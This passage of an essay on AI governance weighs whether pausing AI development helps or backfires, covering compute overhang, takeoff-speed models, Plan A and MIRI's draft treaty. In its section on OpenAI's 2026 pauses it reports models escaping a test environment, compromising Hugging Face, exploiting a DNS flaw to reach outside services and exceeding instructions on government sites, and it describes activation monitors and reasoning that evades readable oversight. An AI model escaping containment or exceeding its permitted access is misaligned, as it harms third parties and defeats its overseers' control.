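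Some methods carry over only between closely related models. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes how to make a model safer by finding and strengthening a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to safe behaviour. The direction from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model improved a 14-billion-parameter one more than the smaller model's own direction did. But the transfer works only if both models represent information with lists of numbers of the same length, and these two were the only such pair in the study. Anyone can repeat the procedure on a different model, but they have to find the direction again.

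Other methods may stop working altogether. In the thread under the 2023 essay, one participant hoped that developers could monitor AI by reading its written reasoning, but expected designs that can reason without writing to arrive at about the same time as AGI. Newer models already depend less on written reasoning, and years of practice at reading it would help much less if the final system didn't produce any.

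To include this in the ten-against-six example, let t be the share of earlier lessons that still apply in the last two years. Both worlds have those two years, so they cancel out. The shorter world's other four years are worth 4 × t × r2, and the longer world comes out ahead if r1 is more than t × r2 / 2. If 40% of the lessons still apply, early work needs to be just over a fifth as productive as later work. This assumes that the early work keeps its value, which is plausible for general theory but not for research based on a wrong guess about the kind of AI.

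### Who would use the extra years

The comparison so far has assumed the same number of safety researchers in every year. Suppose instead that nobody had founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic with the dangers of AGI in mind, and that no well-known writer had warned about them. Cloud companies might still have developed language models, somewhat later, and sold them as dull office software. When a model misled customers or manipulated its performance figures, the company would have added a dashboard and changed little else. Someone would eventually have noticed that larger models worked much better, and by then chips would have been cheap enough to scale them up very quickly. Superintelligence would have arrived later, but hardly anyone would have used the extra years to work on safety.

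This story is invented, so it isn't evidence that things would have gone this way. It does show that the date of superintelligence and the amount of safety work can change together. The people who worried about AGI probably sped up AI by founding companies to build it. Without them, AI would probably have advanced more slowly, but their safety research would also have been missing.

The effect on the comparison can be very large. Suppose the number of safety researchers grows by 20% a year, starting from the same small group in both worlds.

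| Growth of the field | Longer world | Shorter world | r1 must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × r1 + 2 × r2 | 6 × r2 | 50% of r2 |
| 20% a year throughout | 16.5 × r1 + 9.46 × r2 | 9.93 × r2 | 3% of r2 |
| 20% a year once the paradigm appears | 8 × r1 + 2.2 × r2 | 9.93 × r2 | 97% of r2 |

If the field grows throughout, it is more than four times its original size when the paradigm appears, so the last two years produce nearly as much work as the shorter world's six. This is why Ord recommended recruiting and building up resources first and leaving most of the specialised research until later. But if people join only after they see impressive AI, the longer world gets almost nothing from its early years. The truth is probably in between, since some people, including Yudkowsky, were already worried before deep learning worked, but not many.

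More time can also bring in careless developers. A reader of Byrnes's essay imagined that AI begins to automate research while three companies lead. One of them focuses on safety, so perhaps a third of the automated research goes to alignment. Two years later, five more companies have joined, none of which cares much about safety, and the share is an eighth. The amount of alignment research is the same in both cases, because one company is still doing it, but it has to keep up with more capability research.

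These arguments are stronger against postponing deep learning in 2012 than against slowing it now. Language models already exist, and many people study them, so if superintelligence comes from something similar, every year of delay is another year with the right kind of system. Ten such years are better than six, as long as safety research continues. One reader of Sotala's post made a similar argument in 2022, when the models were far weaker. Someone who agrees with the 2023 essay would answer that the decisive system still hasn't appeared, so a delay now would mostly add years without it.

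## Whether a delay makes the later takeoff faster

In a 2022 online discussion, a reader asked whether human-level AI would have been safer if it had arrived in 1999 rather than 2029. In the reader's example, the 1999 AI could run only on an expensive, specialised supercomputer, of which the world had just one or two, and it couldn't spread to ordinary computers or would gain little by doing so. The 2029 AI could run on dozens or even billions of machines.

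Inventing AI in 1999 might well have been safer, because hardware would not have had time to accumulate as it does when the insight comes late. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the price of one AI in 1999 would pay for about 33,000 copies in 2029. But the reader added that a lot depends on how hard it would have been to run the AI on more hardware. If building more supercomputers or adapting the program to ordinary machines had taken years, people could have experimented in relative safety, but if it had taken months, the catastrophe would only have come earlier, in about 2000.

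Many people worry that a deliberate pause would have the same effect as waiting until 2029. Their argument has four premises:

1. Chips, algorithms and other inputs to AI keep growing during the pause.
2. The pause ends.
3. Developers then use the stored inputs quickly, so capability rises faster than it would have without a pause.
4. The faster rise adds more danger than the pause removed.

Anyone who says a pause does net harm because of the overhang needs all four. Someone who thinks the faster rise cancels only part of the benefit should still want a pause, though less strongly. The August 2023 essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* objects that people often don't make clear which of these they mean.

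### The case for starting early

OpenAI used the overhang argument in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which compared futures where AGI comes soon or late and the takeoff after it is slow or fast. Many people at the company thought the safest combination was AGI soon with a slow takeoff. They expected short timelines to leave less unused compute and make coordination easier, and a slow takeoff to give them more time to solve safety problems by experiment. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this conclusion, since it supported roughly what the company was already doing. But OpenAI also said that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased training compute.

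The LessWrong post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* made a similar case that year. People who discussed the idea added that short timelines would give Chinese companies less time to catch up, which might reduce the pressure to rush. One of them said this effect matters a lot if the alternative is AGI in thirty years, but not much if it is AGI in ten.

AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire. Belrose thinks alignment research advances by testing ideas on real models. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and in Belrose's view their theories achieved little and spread some misleading ideas. Belrose argued that a pause would bring those conditions back, and researchers would come to accept plausible but mistaken ideas because they couldn't test them. Capabilities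 would then rise sharply when the pause ended. Belrose also expected a pause to push AI work into countries that hadn't joined it.

The comparison with the years before 2020 seems too pessimistic. During a pause on training new models, researchers could keep experimenting with existing ones. They would eventually run out of new things to learn from them, but probably not in the first year or two.

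### Whether the inputs keep growing

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* mainly disputes the premise that inputs to AI would keep growing as before during a pause. These inputs are hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, which includes tools for large training runs and having enough very capable people in one place. The essay argues that a pause would reduce demand for all three. Companies would order fewer chips, chipmakers would invest less in new factories, and fewer people would enter the field.

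Slower growth in compute during a pause could make a big difference. Suppose the largest available cluster would grow fourfold a year without a pause, but only by half each year during one. After three years, it would be 64 times its original size without the pause and about 3.4 times with it. A developer who resumed training would have some unused compute, but far less than an unpaused developer would have had.

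A pause that capped only the largest training runs might not reduce demand for chips as much, because companies would still need them to sell access to their existing models. The essay's reply is therefore most convincing for a pause that makes the whole industry less profitable, but companies would also fight that kind of pause hardest.

### Whether the pause ends

Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI governance researcher, replied that some pauses could last until AGI arrives. If governments capped training compute slightly below the level that AGI would need under present methods, developers might still reach AGI with better algorithms and by letting models use more compute for each answer. Governments would never have to lift the cap, so developers would not suddenly scale up training with compute that had accumulated during the pause. This kind of pause would not prevent AGI, so people who want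 to prevent it would need a broader one.

A supporter of international regulation told Belrose that nobody was proposing to stop for a while and then drop all limits, and that a temporary halt was meant to give governments time to agree on rules that would outlast it. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stop-gap doesn't guarantee that a treaty will follow, and that supporters should say whether a pause would still be worth having without one. This is a reasonable demand, because the overhang argument applies much more strongly to a pause with no plan for its end than to one that governments can only relax step by step.

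Much of the disagreement about pausing is about how dangerous AI is. Belrose would oppose a worldwide pause even if it worked. Enforcing it would probably require some kind of global government, and Belrose put the chance that this led to tyranny at roughly 30 to 40%, compared with 1 to 2% for a catastrophe from failed alignment. Someone who accepts these numbers should reject the pause whether or not it creates an overhang. But the AI Futures Project, in its example, put the risk from a full-speed takeoff at 75%, and a reader who agreed with that figure could accept the same risk of tyranny and still want the pause.

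### How quickly developers could catch up

Even a large overhang does little harm if it takes years to use. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that developers have to do much of the work of scaling up in sequence. A company that comes out of a pause with a hundred times more chips than it has ever used in one training run still has to connect them, find out what breaks, and learn which of its methods work at that size. The essay treats the 2023 hardware shortage as strong evidence that too many bottlenecks remained for a pause to produce a sudden jump. It concedes that a jump would be more likely if the pause held back only one input while the others grew at their usual speed.

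Stein-Perlman doubted that the cost of compute was limiting training runs. In 2023 the largest runs had only recently passed $10 million, although several companies could have afforded $1 billion. Perhaps returns fell sharply when a developer scaled up more than a hundredfold from models it already understood, or perhaps nobody could get so many chips to work together. A developer would face the same obstacles after a pause. Companies have since increased their training budgets greatly, so they did have room to grow in 2023, but they took years to use it.

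Stein-Perlman also thought a pause would make the later takeoff steeper, but by less than people assumed, because they were comparing it with steady progress. Even without a pause, the takeoff would get steeper near the end because AI speeds up AI research.

How much a pause shortens the later takeoff depends on how long developers need to use up the overhang, compared with how long the takeoff would have lasted without the pause. Suppose it would have lasted two years. If developers need 18 months to use up the overhang, researchers lose six months with the most advanced models. They lose nearly all of the two years only if developers finish within a few months, which is unlikely according to the essay.

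### What the lost months are worth

One commenter guessed in 2023 that hardware and algorithms contribute about equally to AI progress, and that hardware would keep improving during a pause. On those assumptions, a six-month pause would shorten later development by about three months. Researchers would gain about three months overall, but they would have more time with weaker models and less with stronger ones.

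Giving up three late months to gain six early ones is a good trade if a late month is worth less than two early ones. If a late month is worth three, researchers give up the equivalent of nine early months to gain six. They would also know less overall when dangerous systems arrived, because some of the algorithms research they skipped would have taught them about safety too.

The view that late time is worth more supports the overhang argument, but it also suggests a way to avoid the problem. Another participant in the 2023 discussions thought that slowing AI just before it became dangerous was much more valuable than slowing it earlier, which supports the case Grace mentions for saving a limited delay for later. But the right moment is hard to recognise. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* gives an example in which capability rises from 0 to 10 points, and notes that the argument for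 steady progress assumes people know the danger starts at 10. If it starts at 7, or at 2, the catastrophe may come before the valuable late months.

Stein-Perlman gave total time more weight than Belrose did, being more pessimistic about how hard alignment is and more optimistic that current research would still be useful later. On that view, a moderate delay is worth a small overhang.

### Trading one overhang for another

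Maxime Riché's *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* distinguishes three overhangs: how much more money developers could invest in training, how much more computing each dollar could buy, and how much more capability software could get from each unit of computing. Riché measures each in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and adds them up.

The takeoff starts when the combined amount that developers have used from all the pools reaches a fixed total. Each pool's size is also fixed, so the combined amount left at that point is always the same. Developers who have made less use of better software must have spent more or had better chips to reach that total. A pause can therefore shrink one overhang, the unused part of a pool, only by enlarging another.

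This matters because developers can use some overhangs faster than others. Building a supercomputer takes months, but AI researchers can rewrite software almost at once. The table below shows a simplified version with invented numbers, in which software research pauses while spending and chips continue to grow. The speed column shows how many orders of magnitude of progress per year come from each order of magnitude that remains.

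| Input | Speed | Left at takeoff, no pause | Left at takeoff, software pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hardware | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Software | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Total left | | 8 | 8 |
| Takeoff speed at the start | | 15 a year | 19.5 a year |

The same total remains in both cases, but the takeoff starts 30% faster after the pause because more of what remains is software.

Riché's own runs test faster investment, which has a similar effect. When developers use up the investment overhang three times as fast before the takeoff, the takeoff's maximum speed rises from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year. The effect is much larger when Riché's model accounts for a company's ability to run many copies of an AI on the chips that trained it. A developer that invests a hundred times as much and trains for the same length of time typically gets an AI ten times as large, trained on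 ten times the data, and can then run ten times as many copies to do AI research. With these copies included, using up the overhang three times as fast raises the maximum speed from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year.

This counts against OpenAI's 2023 position. Spending more on training brings AGI sooner, but in Riché's model AGI then arrives while software can still improve a lot and many more AI researchers are available to improve it, so the takeoff is faster. The exception is a timeline long enough that developers would reach the maximum budget before the takeoff anyway. In that case, spending early doesn't change the takeoff's speed, and it gives people longer to study capable models.

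A commenter objected that Riché treats the investment overhang as fixed, when it doubles every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips. The model therefore underestimates the benefit of using the overhang early, which would restore some of OpenAI's case. Riché also tried raising investment in the more detailed compute-centric model of takeoff speeds and again got a faster takeoff, but didn't think this confirmed the simpler model. Several of the simpler model's constants are arbitrary, and Riché warned that the model, which took 33 hours of work, might be wrong in important ways. The figures of 24 and 52 are unreliable as forecasts. The reasoning about fixed totals is sounder, and it means that pausing work on algorithms and pausing spending could change the speed of takeoff in opposite directions.

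### When a faster takeoff is less dangerous

A faster takeoff is not always more dangerous, though people usually assume it is. Gan works through an example in which a pause makes the rest of the takeoff faster but still lowers the risk, even though safety research achieves nothing. The example uses the earlier scenario, in which an AI company at full speed completes the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

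The company pauses for the first 12 months while its compute keeps doubling every six. It then goes back to spending half its compute on capability research. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. Leaving out the boost from better models, which is the same at each capability level with or without the pause, the research done between month s and month t is proportional to

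2^(t/12) − 2^(s/12).

At full speed, the takeoff runs from month 0 to month 18 and takes 2.83 − 1 = 1.83 units of research. A company that starts in month 12 finishes when 2^(t/12) − 2 = 1.83, at about month 23.2. The year-long pause therefore delays the end of the takeoff by only 5.2 months. The company crosses the first capability levels twice as fast as it would at full speed, and the last ones about 35% faster.

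During the delay, the company keeps running its first model, which is not very dangerous, and this adds 0.028 to the total hazard. Afterwards, it spends less time at each later level, where the models are far more dangerous to run, and this reduces the hazard by 0.201. Together, these changes lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70%.

All of this saving comes from the overhang. If compute had not grown during the pause, the company would have resumed at its old speed. This result is nearly the opposite of the usual argument.

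The benefit depends heavily on when the pause begins, however. The amount saved changes little with the start date, but a later pause adds more risk while it lasts because the current model is more dangerous by then. A pause that begins in month 12.8 leaves the total risk unchanged, and any later pause raises it. When Gan stretches the full-speed takeoff to 36 months, a pause at the start lowers the risk by only 2.3 points, and the break-even point moves to month 30. The result also depends on later models being more dangerous to operate. If every model carried the same monthly hazard, the pause would do nothing but add 5.2 months of exposure.

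### If haste itself is dangerous

Gan's result assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed (b = 1 in the earlier formula), so the faster catch-up adds no step hazard in total. People who worry about an overhang usually expect b to exceed 1.

If b is 2 and the hazards at full speed stay the same, the first levels after the pause have twice as much step hazard as before and the last ones about 35% more. This adds roughly 0.29 to the hazard over the whole takeoff, which outweighs the saving and raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 78%. In this scenario, the early pause stops helping once b passes about 1.6. Since nobody has measured b, we can't use the model to determine whether an overhang makes a pause without safety research better or worse.

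Gan acknowledges this limit and notes that the AI Futures Project also worries that compute left unused under an international agreement could allow a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, and Gan says it lists a compute overhang as one way this could happen.

At Gan's reference productivity, a one-year pause that moves capability compute to safety research leaves a 20% risk if the company then resumes with its full research share, and a 15% risk if it repeats its original path at the original pace. Part of the difference arises because a faster takeoff leaves less time for safety research, but the first pause also starts six weeks later, which may explain some of it. A regulator could therefore deal with much of the overhang by limiting how fast developers advance after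 a pause as well as during it.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Two recent pauses offer a little evidence about how this works in practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts that in July OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI also had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical.

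OpenAI used the time to better isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of one of the most serious alerts. The monitoring uses about 20% of the inference compute it covers. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused great cost and delay, and that it was moving safety and alignment work to the secure systems first.

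Another pause followed in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Experimental models had exploited a flaw in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach outside services. When training resumed, OpenAI barred its frontier models from the internet, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

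These pauses show that a leading developer can stop valuable training runs at short notice and use the time for specific safety work. They also show that two weeks may not be enough. OpenAI had strengthened its barriers to the internet in August, but its models got past them in September.

They provide almost no evidence about the overhang. If compute doubles every six months, it grows by about 5% in two weeks and 4% in 11 days, which in Gan's model would speed up research by 2 or 3%. Nobody could separate such a small rebound from the normal variation in AI progress, especially since OpenAI resumed with new monitoring and security rules that slowed it down. Other companies also continued to buy chips and improve algorithms as usual. Anthropic, for example, said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

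The two pauses are a little more useful as evidence about the premise that pauses end. Both ended quickly, as expected when one company pauses alone and its rivals keep working. OpenAI said in September that it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Pauses this short let very little compute accumulate, so it would take 26 two-week pauses to add up to the year in Gan's scenario.

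## Holding back chips or holding back algorithms

Governments that want to pause AI development for years rather than weeks have to decide what to restrict. Capability depends on both compute and algorithms, so they could limit chips, research into better methods, or both. If they limit only one, developers can keep improving the other.

Suppose a treaty caps the largest training runs, and better algorithms then cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. After five years, a run at the cap would achieve what would have taken 243 times as much compute when the treaty began, so the cap would no longer prevent much. How serious this problem is depends on whether algorithms would keep improving at that rate when researchers can't get more chips.

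### Whether algorithms can advance without more chips

Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, so a shortage of compute may slow this work too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model on this idea. It predicts METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. In the model, the horizon depends on A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Efficiency improves according to

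growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β,

where E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

If compute for experiments grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Compute therefore helps both through larger training runs and through better algorithms. The growth rate of the time horizon becomes proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, each doubling of the horizon takes twice as long.

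The model implies that when algorithms stay the same, each doubling of training compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. A single slope, fitted to 30 data points, explained 91% of the variation in horizon within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after a correction for how well each model's size suited its amount of training data.

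The fit is good, though gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. But it tests only the link between training compute and ability, not whether algorithms would stall without more experiments, which matters most for a treaty.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. On the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029, but with the slowdown it would take until 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. Some slowdown may come without a treaty. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger clusters take longer to build and that investors will want to see returns before they pay for the next one.

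The forecast assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit progress, so it rules out AI rapidly improving its own software on a fixed set of chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation assumes that staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, and AI could make research labour grow much faster. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that labour already matters more than the model allows. The forecast is probably most useful for the period before AI does most AI research.

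The same formula gives an estimate of the effect of a complete freeze on compute. Algorithms would keep improving, but more and more slowly. This table shows their efficiency relative to the day the freeze began, assuming it had been tripling every year until then.

| Years since the freeze | If the old trend continued | Frozen compute, β = 0.5 | Frozen compute, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 times | 14 times | 6.5 times |
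| 10 | 59,000 times | 42 times | 12 times |

If the model is right, freezing compute would also prevent most progress in algorithms. A cap on only the largest training runs would prevent much less of it, because developers could still buy more chips for small experiments.

### Where the figure of 90% comes from

A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement of a plan to delay superintelligence wrote that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, and therefore doubted that a small laboratory could reach superintelligence without a lot of compute. The reader cited no source, but the most likely one is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which gives a figure of 88%.

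Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made the pre-training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which ones were responsible. They took a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and undid its improvements one at a time to see how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had each less than doubled its efficiency.

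They also trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute, and to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to the compute of 2023 gave a total gain from algorithms of about 3,360 times:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Grows with scale? |
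|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | yes |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times | yes |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6 times | no |

The two changes that grow with scale give a combined gain of about 1,300 times. Because gains multiply, it makes sense to compare them in factors of ten. These two changes account for 3.1 of the 3.5 factors of ten in the total gain, hence the 88% figure.

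This estimate is a large extrapolation, because the biggest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and leading models have many thousands of times more. It also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since. Still, the two changes accounted for most of the gain even when the researchers raised or lowered the measured difference in scaling by 25%.

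The 88% is the share of the benefit of past discoveries that a developer gets only by training at large scale. It doesn't measure how much compute it took to make those discoveries. A secret project with few chips would therefore gain little from such discoveries, even if it could read about all of them. But a treaty that froze compute at today's level would let developers keep using everything that works at today's already enormous scale.

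Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to expect that limits on compute would also slow discovery. Researchers without large clusters may discard an improvement that looks modest in small tests and shows its value only in large ones. They also found that part of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from growth in compute. If a company trains the same kind of transformer with more compute each year, its efficiency compared with an LSTM appears to rise by 63% a year, although the algorithm hasn't changed. The threefold yearly improvement therefore can't be counted on to continue once compute stops growing.

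However, the 88% comes from only two changes, and most of it from one. Two examples are too few to predict what the next important discovery will need, especially if it belongs to a new paradigm.

### Four designs for an agreement

The best-known recent proposal restrains algorithms much more than chips. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a detailed scenario called Plan A, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* has six authors, including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

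Others have proposed restraining compute while algorithms advance, or dismantling the industry that makes AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from MIRI that would limit both training compute and research.

| Design | Chips | Algorithms | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|---|
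| Plan A | Supply grows under joint supervision | Governments slow them and ban dangerous kinds | until 2040 |
| Compute-limited variant | Heavy restrictions on supply | Research continues | 15 to 30 years, by one guess |
| Dismantling | Governments destroy many chips and the means to make more | Few restrictions | decades |
| MIRI's draft | People keep them, but large training runs stop | Governments ban research towards superintelligence | decades if necessary |

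In Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. AI keeps improving, mostly through bigger training runs, until it matches top human experts in 2035. Development then pauses for five years. Companies must publish their research methods, and governments decide which ones are too dangerous to use. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the agreement has to work even if each country expects the other to cheat. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them to data centres that both can audit.

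It is less clear that governments could control algorithms this well. A critic of the plan imagines an Indian company publishing a paper about a training dataset meant to make its AI more pleasant to use. Some academics suspect that the dataset also made the AI smarter, but the standard tests don't show it, and the paper is too vague for them to reconstruct what the company did. By the time American regulators have discussed this with Indian ones, several other companies have copied the method. Months later, there are hints that the method makes models more inclined to scheme, and the president has to persuade other leaders to give up something everybody already uses. The critic doubts that such regulation could slow progress by more than half. The scenario realistically shows how regulators handle a technical change whose importance is unclear.

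Compulsory publication might even speed up algorithmic progress. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. The Plan A team, however, expects publication to weaken the commercial reason for racing, since rivals could copy any discovery. One member of the team has since conceded that most of the slowdown in research would have to come from regulators, not from publication.

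Chips are physical objects that only a few companies can design and make, so governments should find them easier to control than algorithms. A follow-up post from the same group, *Additional research for Plan A*, accepts that limiting mainly compute would be more enforceable. A participant in the discussion of the plan guessed that heavy compute restrictions alone would in many cases gain 15 to 30 years. Whitfill and Gundlach's evidence makes this plausible, but only if AI can't make up for the missing chips by doing research more cleverly.

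A proposal that goes further is to dismantle the chip industry by having governments destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them, and the machines those factories depend on. The critic who proposed this estimated that if the agreement later failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, which would give diplomats time to restore the agreement.

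A member of the Plan A team thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. A country with 100,000 hidden AI chips could have a great deal of power if nobody else had any, particularly after ten more years of better algorithms, but wouldn't have much in a world full of them. The critic replied that chips mostly wear out after about five years and that a secret project would have no large robot industry to take over. Another objection is that people would have little advanced AI to help with safety research during the pause. This matters a lot to anyone who expects AI to do most of that research, but little to people who think alignment needs decades of human thought.

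### Limiting both

MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training runs that use more than 10^24 operations. Authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone could carry out smaller runs freely. The open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B used about four and five times the upper limit. People could keep using existing AI, and researchers could still develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

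Scher and colleagues explain that limiting only compute or only algorithms would let capability rise through the other. They think banning research is normally a bad idea but necessary in this case. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the smallest cluster inspectors had to monitor to give the same assurance would shrink by two-thirds each year, until they had to monitor ordinary home computers. Algorithms can also improve in jumps, which might give little warning. One estimate credits the transformer alone with a 7.2-fold gain, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate.

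If a freeze on compute also slows algorithmic progress, home computers will take much longer to become dangerous than this calculation suggests. A ban on research would then be less urgent, but it would still guard against sudden jumps. MIRI's limits apply to the size of each training run, so they wouldn't by themselves stop researchers from doing many small experiments.

To verify compliance, governments would need to know where the chips are and what people use them for. They would monitor research through methods such as interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work. If a country broke the agreement, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go further if necessary.

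The treaty keeps existing chips because its drafters wanted something governments might accept. They acknowledge that this leaves less time to react if a country abandons the agreement, and that decommissioning the chips and the supply chain might extend this time to a decade or more. They also say the world needs to stop before anyone trains an AI that can do much of the work of AI research. After that, inspectors would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. The leading companies may be close to that point or already past it, so the 2025 draft would probably need stricter controls on use if governments adopted it today.

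### The dry tinder objection

The main argument against Plan A's approach to chips comes from Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, which the Plan A team attributes to Tom Davidson. Davidson compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings to study the fire. Plan A stops software progress just before AI takes over AI research, but the supply of chips keeps growing. This creates the same overhang problem as the pauses discussed so far, on a much larger scale.

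In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, the growth by 2033 would make it about 25 times faster (5 × 5), and the full ten-thousandfold growth by 2040 would make it about 600 times faster (5^4).

The factor of five is only an estimate. In Li Gan's takeoff model, for example, research speed rises with the square root of compute, which gives smaller numbers. This table shows how each assumption would change an explosion that would otherwise have taken a year.

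| Growth in compute | Five times faster per tenfold | Square root of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 73 days | 115 days |
| 100 times | 15 days | 37 days |
| 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4 days |

Compute growth is also uncertain. Davidson used the middle of the AI Futures Project's range for 2034 to 2040. Using the ends of that range instead would make the explosion about 240 or 1,600 times faster by 2040.

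Someone who replied to Davidson objected that these figures can't be right, because some steps take time however many chips are available. If researchers have to wait a week for a result, more compute won't shorten the wait. Squeezing a year into a day would mean getting around almost every such delay at once, with no time to test the workarounds.

Suppose eight weeks of the year are spent on waiting that nobody can shorten. If everything else runs at 25 times the speed, the explosion takes about 68 days, and at 625 times the speed it takes about 56. The second hundredfold increase in compute therefore saves only about 12 days. The objection makes an explosion within a day very unlikely, but Davidson's argument doesn't depend on one. Even two months is much too short for governments to negotiate a new agreement or for researchers to learn much from each new model.

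Davidson adds that more companies and countries would become capable of a fast explosion through the 2030s, and each might fear that another would go first. Researchers would have published many powerful algorithms that governments had forbidden, so capability could jump as soon as a developer ignored the ban.

### How much the tinder matters

Whether these dangers outweigh the benefits of Plan A depends on how dangerous AI would be without it. Davidson notes that if an explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up can't do much more harm. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk was only 10%, the extra chips could create a new danger.

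One member of the Plan A team has put the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years at about 50%. Suppose that is right, and that the risk is 2% if the deal holds. One person might put the risk at 10% without a deal and 40% after a failed one. The total risk with the deal is then 21% (half of 2% plus half of 40%), which is higher than 10%, so this person should reject Plan A. Someone else might put the risk at 75% without a deal and 95% after a failed one. The total with the deal is then about 49%, which is lower than 75%, so this person should accept it.

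Plan A acknowledges the problem and proposes a safeguard called mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would put its large data centres where the other could shut them down or destroy them if the agreement collapsed. Davidson worries most that leaders would hesitate to carry this out, because both countries would lose their data centres and, by the late 2030s, much of an economy that depended on robots and chip factories. The threat works only if leaders stay convinced, even after several changes of government, that a fast explosion would be worse than this loss.

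Despite all this, there are two main reasons to let compute grow. The first is that extra compute lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. For example, a very large model that writes its reasoning in words may be as capable as a smaller one that reasons in "neuralese", lists of numbers that people can't read. Governments could ban neuralese and let companies make up the difference with more chips. The second reason is that algorithms are information, so they can leak. A secret project could use a leaked algorithm at once, but it would need a physical data centre to get more compute.

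Davidson agrees that more readable reasoning is a big advantage, but points out that people will eventually have to learn to align neuralese models. To limit the risk from leaks, companies could improve their security and favour algorithms that work well only with a lot of compute. Gundlach's results suggest that such algorithms exist and have been very important.

Davidson leans towards limiting chips first and letting software advance slowly, but is unsure which approach is safer. Limiting chips first keeps options open, because governments can still build data centres if software turns out to be too dangerous. If they build the data centres first and then find that they can't verify the agreement, they will have to persuade countries to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world. I find this a convincing reason to limit chips first, since that mistake would be much easier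 to correct.

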